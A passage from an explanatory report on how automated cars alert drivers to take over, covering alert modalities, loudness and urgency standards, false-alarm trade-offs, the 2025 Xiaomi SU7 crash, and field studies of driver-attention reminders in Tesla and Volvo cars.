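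Drivers can miss sound alerts, however. Pi-Ruano and colleagues point out that music and road noise can mask them, and that a phone call or a talkative passenger can compete with them. *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving* found that people were less responsive to sounds during automated driving than when stationary, and recommends some caution about using sound alerts for handovers.

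A visual signal is better at explaining an alert than at attracting attention to it. A symbol can stay on after the sound stops, so a driver who looks up late can still see what the alert is about. In *Human Factors Design Guidance for Driver-Vehicle Interfaces*, a handbook for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2016) recommend pairing any display low on the dashboard with a sound or a vibration.

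### Vibration and combined alerts

A vibrating seat or steering wheel can also alert a driver who is looking away, and it works when the cabin is too loud for a chime. But the driver has to be touching the seat or wheel, and thick clothing or the car's own vibration can dampen the signal, as *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* notes. The signal's meaning is also unclear. When participants in an NHTSA experiment judged what kind of message each signal was, their most common answer for every vibration they felt on its own was a social notification. A driver who mistakes a warning for a new text may not look at the road.

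An alert that combines light, sound or vibration gives the driver more than one chance to notice it. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared all seven combinations of the three. People responded fastest when all three were used together.

Adding signals can also slow a driver's response. In a 2006 study by Lee and colleagues that Campbell and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to brake after a warning that combined signals. Lee's group suggested that this happens when people perceive the parts as separate messages and have to process each one. The parts should therefore match closely enough for the driver to perceive them as one alert.

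### Loudness

Engineers judge an alert's loudness against the masked threshold, the quietest level at which a person can hear a sound over the background noise. Campbell and colleagues recommend that an alert be 10 to 30 decibels above that threshold, ideally at least 15, and never louder than 90 dBA (decibels adjusted for human hearing). An alert more than 30 decibels above the threshold may startle the driver. If the cabin is so noisy that the masked threshold is above 75 dBA, an alert cannot be 15 decibels louder without exceeding the 90 dBA maximum.

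NHTSA tested 15 tones and voice messages on real roads in a compact car, a sedan and an SUV. Music interfered with alerts played at 65 dBA, and open windows interfered even more. Louder alerts help, and they may not need the full 15-decibel margin. Campbell and colleagues describe a road experiment with cabin noise of 73 to 76 dBA, in which alerts at 75 dBA kept their urgency better than alerts at 65 dBA. That result applies only to alerts participants heard, so it does not show how many people would miss one.

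A binding US rule on collision warnings, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is published in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations. From September 2029, new cars will have to mute other audio when the warning sounds, or turn it down to within five decibels of the cabin noise. The warning itself must be 15 to 30 decibels above the cabin noise, but testers measure this with the windows closed. A car could pass and still have a warning that its driver struggles to hear with a window down.

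### Pitch, pulse rate and urgency

People judge a sound as more urgent when it is high-pitched and pulses quickly. In Campbell's guidance, an urgent sound might be 800 Hz with six pulses a second, and a less urgent one 200 Hz with 1.5 pulses a second. Drivers can also recognise the faster rhythm sooner, because the second pulse starts a sixth of a second after the first instead of two-thirds of a second after it.

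Urgent sounds generally produce faster reactions. NHTSA surprised participants with either an urgent warning or an ordinary notification when there was no danger. Those who heard the warning slowed down more and scanned the road more. They also looked back at the road slightly sooner, though that difference may be due to chance.

An alert that is too urgent can make driving worse. In a simulator study by Baldwin and May (2011), which Campbell and colleagues describe, drivers heard either "Danger" or "Caution", played loudly or quietly. They crashed most often after a loud "Danger", and least often after a quiet "Danger" or a loud "Caution". One urgent feature seems to be enough, and two may startle people into a poor response.

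In a laboratory experiment, NHTSA found that the sounds people noticed most easily were also the ones they rated most urgent and most annoying. In another study in Campbell's handbook, participants thought a warning tone had the right level of urgency, but more than half said they would turn it off. Testing only reaction times would not reveal this problem.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as urgent. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses a single beep at 200 to 300 Hz and 50 to 70 decibels for the basic request, and two beeps at 400 to 500 Hz and 80 to 90 decibels for the urgent one. Even the urgent beep is below the 800 Hz minimum in the US rule on collision warnings. Because the two requests differ in pitch, loudness and repetition, comparing them cannot show which feature matters.

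### Tones or words?

Drivers usually respond more slowly to spoken warnings than to tones, partly because speech takes time. At 200 words a minute, the fastest rate Campbell and colleagues recommend, "Danger" takes about 0.3 seconds. "Vehicle stopped ahead" takes 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 25 metres. They give "There is a slow-moving vehicle ahead. Merge to the right." as an example of a message to avoid. At 150 words a minute, it takes four seconds, and the same car travels 111 metres. A driver can look up at the first word, but she has to wait for the end to learn which way to go.

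Campbell and colleagues suggest using a single word when a collision is imminent, and up to four pieces of information when there is more time. Speech is most useful when the driver can't see the reason for the alert, such as a car braking ahead of the one in front.

Drivers also have to learn what each tone means. The US military's design standard allows no more than four different tones if people must tell them apart reliably. A familiar sound, such as a car horn or skidding tyres, needs no learning, and in some simulator studies drivers reacted to one faster than to a tone or speech. But Graham (1999) found that drivers were also more likely to respond to a false alarm when it was a familiar sound. Familiar sounds are therefore best kept for systems that rarely give false alarms.

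### Pointing towards the hazard

A sound from the left could mean that the hazard is on the left or that the left lane is free. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* calls these "towards-hazard" and "towards-free-lane" warnings, and researchers use both. A driver who confuses the two could steer into the hazard, so carmakers should agree on one convention.

Drivers can tell where a warning sound is coming from to within about 10 to 20 degrees, according to a study that Campbell and colleagues cite. That is accurate enough to distinguish left, right and ahead. But people often confuse sounds directly in front with sounds directly behind, and noise makes all directions harder to judge. A sound that covers a wide range of pitches is easier to locate than one with a narrow range.

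An alert can also describe the traffic or tell the driver what to do. Chu and colleagues summarise two small simulator experiments that compared these approaches. The 24 people tested by Huang and Pitts responded slightly faster to instructions, but the 21 tested by Martinez and Huang processed descriptions slightly faster. Both differences were only marginally significant, so neither approach is clearly quicker.

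### One stage or two?

A two-stage request first tells the driver to pay attention and later tells her to take over. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, a voice says "attention please" 10, 12, 14 or 16 seconds before the collision point, and "take over please" seven seconds before it. This gives the driver three to nine seconds to look up and understand the traffic before she has to act.

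Most of the research in Campbell's handbook favours two-stage warnings, but their effect depends on the form of the first alert. Kiefer and colleagues (2005) found that a single collision warning worked better for distracted drivers than a two-stage one whose first stage was only a light, probably because they were not looking at the light. Lerner and colleagues (2015) found that drivers responded faster to a warning tone if a spoken alert came first, but more slowly if the first alert was also a tone, perhaps because the second tone sounded like a repeat of the first.

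Two-stage alerts seem best suited to planned handovers, such as the end of a permitted stretch of motorway. In an emergency, the second stage may follow so quickly that the change confuses the driver. An early first stage may also seem like a false alarm.

### What the standards require

| Document | What it covers | Main requirements or advice | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCFR's Standard No. 127 | Collision warnings in US cars and light trucks | At least 800 Hz, 6–12 pulses a second, 15–30 dB above cabin noise, steady red symbol | Yes, for vehicles built from September 2029 |
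| ISO 15006 | Sounds from in-vehicle information and control systems | 200–8,000 Hz, with the main tone at 400–2,000 Hz | No |
| ISO/TR 16352 | Warnings in vehicles | 10–15 dB above the masked threshold, at most 90 dBA | No |
| ISO 7731 | Danger signals in workplaces | More than 15 dB above background noise (or a set margin above the masked threshold), 500–2,500 Hz | No |
| ISO 15623 | Forward collision warnings | A timing formula that includes the driver's braking reaction time | No |
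| Campbell and colleagues' handbook | Alerts and displays for drivers | 10–30 dB above the masked threshold, at most 90 dBA | No |

ISO 15006 (ISO, 2011), an international standard that ISO confirmed as current in 2024, limits the pitch of a warning's main tone to allow for age-related hearing loss, which usually affects high pitches first. The standard binds a manufacturer only if a law or contract adopts it. A warning with its main tone between 800 and 2,000 Hz would meet the pitch requirements of both ISO 15006 and the US rule.

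The US rule is so specific because the law requires federal vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms", as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains. A laboratory can measure pitch and pulse rate, but a rule that a warning must "sound urgent" would be hard to enforce. The rule also requires a symbol that stays lit, whereas earlier advice from Campbell and colleagues was to flash an urgent visual warning three or four times a second.

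The rule covers only collision warnings, so it sets no pitch or loudness for takeover requests. It also doesn't require the collision warning to sound in the official test with a vehicle ahead if adaptive cruise control is on, as it normally is when a driver uses a Level 2 (partial automation) system.

### Drivers who cannot rely on sound

The US rule requires a sound and a light but no vibration. A deaf driver who is looking down at a phone could miss both, since the rule puts the light close to her normal view of the road. Hearing loss is common even among professional drivers. Chu and colleagues cite a study of 65,533 drivers of heavy vehicles, of whom 26.8% had some hearing loss. The loss was often worse in the left ear, which could make directional sounds harder to interpret.

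Chu and colleagues tested takeover requests that used no sound. Forty people sat in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 60 mph, and half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. When roadworks blocked the lane, the drivers received a symbol on a screen, a vibration in the seat, or both. They had to brake to switch off the automation, then steer into a clear lane.

| Takeover request | Mean time to first steering or braking | Mean time to two degrees of steering |
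|---|---|---|
| Light and vibration | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |
| Light only | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibration only | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |

Participants responded clearly faster to light and seat vibration together than to either alone, although some had trouble feeling the vibration. Blocking their hearing made no significant difference, but there was little reason to expect one, because none of the requests used sound. The experiment is good evidence for combining light with vibration, but weak evidence of how deaf drivers would perform. The participants had no reported hearing loss, and people who have been deaf for years may have learned to scan the road more.

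The content of the request affected how people drove. Some requests were a plain alarm, some pointed to the safer lane, and some showed where another car was approaching. When requests used light and vibration together, drivers had the fastest first reactions to the plain alarm but also made the most violent manoeuvres. Their peak acceleration averaged 9.1 metres per second squared, about as hard as Tempe police found the Uber car could brake, compared with 8.1 when the request pointed to a lane and 7.6 when it showed the other car.

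Chu and colleagues suggest using a plain alarm when time is short and giving more information when there is time to use it. That seems right, provided the information is easy to interpret. When vibration was the only cue for which way to steer, people took 2.94 seconds to start steering, the slowest result in the experiment.

### Scent

Some researchers have added smells to takeover requests. Tang and colleagues combined peppermint with sound and vibration in a 60-person experiment on waking drivers from light sleep. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) paired peppermint with a beep after about 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving.

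In a pilot test, people took about three seconds to notice the peppermint scent after an experimenter sprayed it, which is a large part of a seven-second time budget. In one condition of the main experiment, the experimenter therefore got the cue to spray three seconds before the beep. Only 2 of 8 people in that condition reported smelling anything, compared with 8 of 13 when the cue came with the beep.

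Mean takeover time was 2.12 seconds with the early scent and 3.78 seconds with sound alone, but the scent probably did not cause the difference. The averages come from only six and nine takeovers, respectively, and most people in the early-scent condition had not noticed a smell. Technical faults also eliminated 21 of the 54 planned trials, and Wang and colleagues treat the results as exploratory. Almost half of the remaining 33 trials ended in a crash, including seven of the 13 in which the scent came with the beep.

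### After the driver looks up

A better signal mainly helps the driver notice sooner. In Chu's experiment, drivers made their first input 0.27 seconds sooner with the best signal than with the worst, and steered 0.43 seconds sooner. At 60 mph, a car travels about 12 metres in 0.43 seconds, which could decide whether it stops in time. But 0.43 seconds is only about a third of the average delay that Zhang and colleagues found for using a handheld device.

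A driver who notices the alert still has to understand the traffic, choose a manoeuvre and bring the car under steady control. In the simulator study *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers' steering took about eight seconds to settle after they took over, and their skin conductance, a sign of stress, was still changing after 10 seconds. In the studies that the paper reviewed, takeover requests came an average of six seconds before the car reached its limit. Even if they noticed the alert at once, many drivers would reach the hazard before their steering had settled unless they slowed down.

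## Why can't the system simply warn earlier?

Drivers handle a hazard better when they have more notice, as Pipkorn and colleagues found on the Swedish test track. But the experimenters had placed the obstacle themselves, so they could time the alert as they liked. On a public road, the car's software has to predict the hazard, and its predictions are less accurate the further ahead it looks.

Suppose the software assumes that the car in front will keep its current speed, but its driver instead brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared. After *t* seconds the predicted position is wrong by ½*at*², where *a* is the unforeseen deceleration. The error is half a metre after one second, 4.5 metres after three and 24.5 metres after seven.

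Jones's master's thesis, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes a trade-off in when to alert the driver. An earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary. The sensors may have misidentified something harmless as a hazard, or the hazard may disappear by itself, for example when a pedestrian who seemed about to step off the kerb stops.

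### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which Mishler and Chen used to analyse drivers' mistakes, also applies to warning systems. A warning system has to turn uncertain evidence into a choice between alerting and staying silent, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Real hazard** | Hit | Miss |
| **No real hazard** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

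Suppose the software gives every situation a danger score and sounds an alert when the score passes a set level, the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer hazards but give more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. That evidence can come from better sensors and software or from waiting until the hazard is closer, but waiting leaves the driver less time to respond. Uber's one-second suppression of braking in Tempe was an extreme case of this kind of waiting.

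### Why most alerts can be false

When real hazards are rare, even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alerts. In a hypothetical example, a car meets 100,000 situations, of which 10 are real hazards. Its software detects 99% of the hazards and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the harmless situations. The driver would get about 100 false alerts and 10 correct ones.

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

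false alerts = 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

share of alerts that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9%

The software classifies 999 out of 1,000 harmless situations correctly, yet only about one in 11 alerts is for a real hazard. This is because the base rate, the share of situations that are hazardous, is only one in 10,000 here.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that a car's warning system can have a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate and still give alerts that seldom signal a real collision. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, made the same point about automated detectors in general, including very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds.

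To see what moving the threshold does, suppose that the danger scores of harmless and hazardous situations form two bell curves of equal width. The invented numbers then put the curves about 5.4 standard deviations apart (*d′* ≈ 5.4), and other thresholds give these results:

| Harmless situations that trigger an alert | Real hazards detected, out of 10 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
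|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.99 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.6 | 10 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 8.8 | 1 | 90% |

With the strictest threshold, most alerts are for real hazards, but the system misses about one hazard in eight instead of one in 100. The share of false alerts also depends on how common hazards are. If only one of the 100,000 situations were a real hazard, even the strictest threshold would give about as many false alerts as true ones.

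Warning earlier is worse than lowering the threshold because the evidence is weaker, so the two curves overlap more. Suppose that alerting a few seconds sooner reduces *d′* from 5.4 to 4. The system would then have to give about 4,700 false alerts instead of 100 to keep detecting 99% of hazards, or miss almost two of the 10 hazards to keep false alerts at 100.

Collision warning systems also give many false alarms in real driving. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a warning system. It gave about one warning per 100 miles, and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would hear 54 false alarms a year. Many of the other warnings probably concerned real vehicles that the driver would have braked for anyway.

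### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People respond less often to alarms that are often false. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to every alarm or to none.

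If drivers did the same with the invented detector, they would respond to 9% of its alerts, including about 0.9 of the 9.9 real ones. With the strictest threshold in the table, they would respond to 90% of the 8.8 real alerts, or about 7.9. A detector that misses more hazards could therefore prevent more crashes. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because 9% is well below the lowest reliability that Bliss's group tested, and a driver can check an alert with a glance at the road.

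However, checking takes time. Lees and Lee cite research, including Bliss and Acton's *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (2003), suggesting that drivers who have had false alarms may intervene only after confirming the cause for themselves. Such drivers respond to an alert by looking up first, so they start to take over later.

Lees and Lee's experiment shows that some needless alarms do much more damage than others. In signal detection theory, every alert without a real hazard is a false alarm. Lees and Lee reserve that term for alarms that seem random to the driver. They call an alarm "unnecessary" if the driver can see what set it off but does not need the warning.

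Sixty-four people aged 20 to 35 drove in a simulator for about 27 minutes, with no automation. One group had no warning system and another had a perfectly accurate one. Two more groups each heard 17 alarms, only five of which signalled a real threat. In one of these groups, the other 12 alarms coincided with harmless events, such as a parking car straightening up. In the second, those 12 sounded 100 metres before or after the harmless events.

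| | Accurate system | System with unnecessary alarms | System with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that signalled a real threat | 5 of 5 | 5 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| How often drivers braked after a needless alarm | No needless alarms | 82% | 35% |
| Average slowdown after a needless alarm | No needless alarms | 12 km/h | 0.8 km/h |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Some of the braking after unnecessary alarms was a response to the event itself, since drivers with no warning system also braked for some of these events. The real threats allow a fairer comparison because all three systems warned of them. In the four threats that developed gradually, drivers used to unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers used to false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warnings.

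The type of system made no significant difference in the one threat that developed suddenly. Crashes were also too rare to compare, so the experiment shows that false alarms change how people avoid a hazard, but it does not show whether they cause more crashes.

Unreliable warnings still helped distracted drivers. Half the participants had to search for phrases on a touchscreen. Among them, drivers with any of the three warning systems released the accelerator sooner than drivers without one. So a warning that is usually wrong may be better than no warning for a driver looking at a screen, at least for the first half hour.

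### Can false alarms be useful?

A driver who hears an alert once in five years may not recognise it, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms. Lees and Lee's results offer limited support for this. Drivers who received unnecessary alarms became more cautious in harmless situations as well as dangerous ones, and they may have learned from the alarms what to look out for. But only alarms that drivers could understand had this effect. The harmless events also resembled the later threats, which made the alarms unusually good practice. Lees and Lee warn that drivers may find such alarms annoying over a longer period.

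A very early takeover request can turn out to be unnecessary, and drivers can mistake it for a false alarm. If a pedestrian steps back from the kerb before the driver looks up from her book, the request will seem random to her even though the software had a good reason for it. A message giving the reason would help. Drivers can also learn the alert sound without experiencing false alarms if the car plays and explains it before a trip.

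Another approach is to adjust the warning threshold to what the driver is doing. A research plan from the US government's Volpe Center proposed delaying or softening a collision warning when the driver is attending to the car ahead, and muting it when she is about to overtake into an open lane. Distracted drivers would then get the earliest warnings, and attentive drivers fewer needless ones. But attention is hard to judge. A system that relied on gaze would have delayed the warning for the drivers in Victor's experiments who watched the road and still crashed.

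*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) notes that false alarms and misses affect trust through separate processes, and that false alarms may do more damage. Lees and Lee similarly distinguish compliance, a driver's willingness to respond to an alert, from reliance, a driver's willingness to depend on the system to point out threats. Accurate warnings also have a drawback. Among Lees and Lee's undistracted drivers, those with the accurate system released the accelerator later than those with no system, possibly because they were waiting for the alarm.

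### Failures that trigger no alert

Waiting for the alarm is most dangerous when the system misses a hazard and gives no alarm. If the software classifies a stationary lorry as a bridge with high confidence, the danger score stays low and the car drives on without alerting the driver. Researchers call this a silent failure. Lowering the alarm threshold does little to help, because the software has detected no sign of a problem.

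TU Dresden (2022) describes a test-track study with three silent failures. The car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the opposite lane, or swerved to avoid an obstacle it had wrongly detected. The car gave no alert in any of these cases, so the driver had to notice the failure from the road or the car's movement.

A second detector can catch some silent failures. If the main software misses 1% of hazards and a backup catches 90% of those, the combined system misses 0.1%. But the backup adds false alarms, and two detectors that use the same camera are likely to miss the same objects. Software can also check for signs of unstable output, such as a classification that keeps changing, as Elaine Herzberg's did in Tempe. Engineers then have to decide how much instability should trigger an alert, which is the same threshold problem.

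Some researchers are trying to make silent failures easier for the driver to spot. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), which is about displays that help drivers anticipate what the car will do, cites a 2023 experiment by Jung, Labriola and Baek, who projected a Level 2 car's planned path onto the windscreen. If the path runs through a stationary lorry, the driver can see the mistake before the car reaches the lorry. This could help Level 2 drivers, who should be watching the road anyway, but it doesn't help someone reading in a Level 3 car.

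### Planned and sudden limits

The trade-off almost disappears when the car is approaching a planned limit. If a Level 3 feature works only on a mapped stretch of motorway, the map shows where that stretch ends. The car can give a minute's notice, or about 1.7 kilometres at 100 km/h, with almost no risk of a false alarm. It can do the same for an exit on the planned route.

A failed sensor, an unexpected obstacle or another sudden problem may leave the system almost no time to warn the driver. In a common kind of crash in recent years, a driver-assistance system switched off a second before impact and told the driver to take over, according to the Chinese news report *临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (刘, 2026).

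Some limits that are sudden for the car are known in advance to somebody else. A road operator decides where to put roadworks well before the barriers go up, but a car without that information won't detect them until they are within range of its sensors. Live map data could turn such a limit into a planned one, as long as the operator keeps the data up to date.

### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

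On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing the three students inside. Its Level 2 system, Navigate on Autopilot, had been driving at 116 km/h. The roadworks diverted traffic onto the opposite side of the road. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, gives the timeline that Xiaomi published three days later:

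| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot came on |
| 22:28:17 | The car gave an attention reminder for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car told the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car gave an "obstacle ahead" alert and began to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver took control, steering left with the brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steered slightly right with the brake pedal at 38% |
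| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hit the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |

The timeline gives only whole seconds, so the time budget was roughly two to four seconds. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts it at no more than three.

The driver responded about one second after the alert, much faster than the 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers in Zhang's meta-analysis. Stopping from 116 km/h at 8 metres per second squared takes 65 metres, a distance the car would cover in two seconds at its original speed. With a three-second time budget, even a driver who braked fully after one second would barely have stopped in time. This driver braked only partway while steering, which is unsurprising because they had only a second to make sense of a diversion in the dark.

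According to TechNode, Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. At 116 km/h, an alert 10 seconds before the barrier would have sounded 322 metres from it. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to respond could have stopped about 170 metres short. Even a driver who took eight seconds, as about one in 100 would on the earlier log-normal estimate, would have almost stopped on reaching the barrier.

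To give that much notice from its sensors alone, the car would have had to recognise a barrier 322 metres away at night. The crashed car had no lidar, which TechNode notes has a longer range than cameras and radar in low light. A sensor with a range of 200 metres would have given 6.2 seconds of warning at most. A live map showing the diversion could have given far more.

False alarms also limited what the car would brake for. TechNode reports that Xiaomi's automatic emergency braking did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails, and connects this to the risk of false braking. Motorways have barriers along much of their length, and on a bend one may briefly be straight ahead. Braking for every such barrier would be dangerous, but a system that ignores all barriers cannot stop for one that blocks the lane.

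In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s for a software update. Wu (2025) reports in *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* that the regulator found defects in how Navigate on Autopilot recognised, warned of and handled certain extreme situations. This is consistent with the software warning late because it detected the barrier late. However, the finding concerns the model as a whole and does not establish the cause of this crash. The timeline also comes from the manufacturer, and Zhu reports that the car's owner, whose fiancée died, was sceptical of Xiaomi's account.

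Two days before the recall, the Chinese government published a draft safety standard that included a test with motorway roadworks similar to those in the crash. The final standard takes effect in January 2027, according to 刘. Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Revamps SU7 With Safety Upgrades After Fatal Crashes* (2026) reports that the new SU7 has lidar and a more advanced radar as standard. For every 32 metres farther away that the software can recognise a barrier, a driver travelling at 116 km/h gains one second to respond.

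## Do attention reminders keep drivers ready on real roads?

An attention reminder can help even when the car fails to recognise a hazard. A car that cannot detect a barrier in the dark may still detect that its driver has stopped watching the road and remind them to look, and the driver may then see the barrier. In Victor's experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but only for half an hour on a test track, whereas owners use similar reminders for months, often alone and with a phone within reach.

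### From sensor reading to lockout

Cars cannot measure attention, so driver monitoring systems measure something that usually goes with it. Many measure the turning force on the steering wheel to infer whether the driver's hands are on it. Others use a cabin camera to track where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. If the reading suggests inattention for longer than a time limit, the car gives a reminder. The reminders escalate if the driver does not respond. Some cars eventually slow down, and some also lock the driver out of the automation for a time.

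Mueller, Gershon and colleagues' *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024) describes how attention reminders worked in Tesla's Autopilot. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. Autopilot and BlueCruise are both Level 2 systems.

| | Tesla Autopilot, 2020 Model 3 | Ford BlueCruise in hands-free mode, 2022 Mustang Mach-E |
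|---|---|---|
| What the car measures | Turning force on the wheel | Direction of the head and eyes |
| First reminder | A silent message and flashing light on the centre screen | A message after 5 seconds of looking away, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument panel |
| Escalation | One short tone, usually after about 15 seconds, then two tones | A chime 3 seconds after a silent reminder, then continuous sound and vibration |
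| Last resort | Continuous tone, slowdown and lockout for the rest of the drive | Braking to 10 km/h or to a stop |
| What ends the sequence | A slight turn of the wheel, or the use of certain controls | Eyes back on the road |

Designers make the first reminders gentle to avoid annoying or startling drivers. The slowdown makes a crash less severe if the driver is asleep or ill, and it puts pressure on a driver who is ignoring the reminders. The lockout penalizes drivers for letting the reminders escalate that far.

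Steering-force sensors can be wrong in both directions. A driver who holds the wheel lightly may get a needless reminder, while one who leans on it can watch a film without getting any. The sensors also detect force only occasionally. In the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated, Autopilot detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on. A camera gives more direct evidence, but it shows only where the eyes are pointing. Ford did not design its camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

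### A month with Autopilot

Mueller's team, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lent 2020 Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation. After an hour and a half of training, each person used the car as their own for a month while cameras filmed the driver, the centre screen and the road. The cars also had built-in cabin cameras, but Autopilot did not yet use them to monitor drivers.

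The participants covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or one every 3.2 miles. At motorway speeds that is about one every three minutes. Drivers ended 98% of the reminders at the silent first stage, after three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a slowdown and lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 (up 26%) |
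| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 (down 64%) |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Time for a driver with both hands off to touch the wheel | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

In week 1, most reminders went to people who were already touching the wheel, but by week 4, most went to people with both hands off (last row). Multiplying these shares by the reminder rates in the first row suggests that reminders to hands-off drivers rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, a much larger increase than the 26% rise in the overall rate. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not judge hand position in about a fifth of the video.

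Drivers also spent more time on activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone or eating. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time spent on these activities was nine percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by the same amount. After a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner than in week 1.

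Autopilot's reminders got drivers to nudge the wheel, as required, but not to watch the road more than before. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder. This fell to 56% during the reminder, because they looked at the message on the centre screen, and was 74% afterwards.

### Did drivers learn the timer or learn to behave?

These results may mean that drivers learned how long they could ignore the road. They had up to 15 seconds before the first tone, and a small movement of the wheel gave them more time. Mueller and colleagues call these gaps "windows of opportunity". If so, the fall in escalations is not reassuring, because drivers had only become good at responding just in time.

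The same team also suggests, more hopefully, that drivers can learn from firm safeguards. Escalations and lockouts, the unpleasant parts of the sequence, both became rarer. If drivers adapt to the timer they are given, they might learn to look away less in a car with a shorter timer and faster escalation. The researchers also suggest a system that counts reminders, so that a driver who has needed five in ten minutes gets a stronger response the next time. They say this idea still needs testing.

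The two readings are compatible. Autopilot penalised drivers for ignoring reminders but not for triggering them, so they learned to ignore fewer even as they triggered more. This pattern supports stricter monitoring in principle, but the study did not test a stricter monitor and had no group driving without safeguards. Escalations may have fallen partly because drivers learned to notice a silent icon on an unfamiliar screen.

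The evidence on lockouts is especially limited. Only four of the 14 drivers were locked out, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases within two seconds, so the message may not have been clear to them. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the reminder sequence began, so having a hand on the wheel did not guarantee that the driver would notice a reminder.

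The researchers analysed video only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, which leaves out what drivers did during the rest of the trip. They also don't know whether behaviour had settled by week 4.

### The Volvo studies

The Tesla study cannot show whether people paid less attention than when driving by hand. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 29 people around Boston, who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, checks for steering force and tells drivers to steer if they let go for too long. The team recorded how often drivers had both hands off the wheel or did something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or the touchscreen.

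In the second fortnight, people were more likely to do these things with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the participants were split into three groups. In the first two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist rose between the first fortnight and the second, while in the third it was high from the start. The team's 2021 analysis of ten drivers had also found a difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving, but only in the last two weeks.

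The third group had the strongest reminders. After the second update, the steering icon turned from amber to red as the warning continued, and repeating tones built up to a pulse. Yet this group spent 22.6% of its motorway driving, with or without automation, on other tasks that required eyes and hands, compared with 13.4% and 11.8% in the other two groups.

This does not show that stronger reminders backfire. The researchers stressed the automation's benefits when training the third group and its limits when training the others. Most of the difference came from time spent holding a phone, which one or two habitual phone users in a group of nine could explain. The first update, which both later groups had, also made the automated steering cut out less often, so drivers had less reason to keep hold of the wheel.

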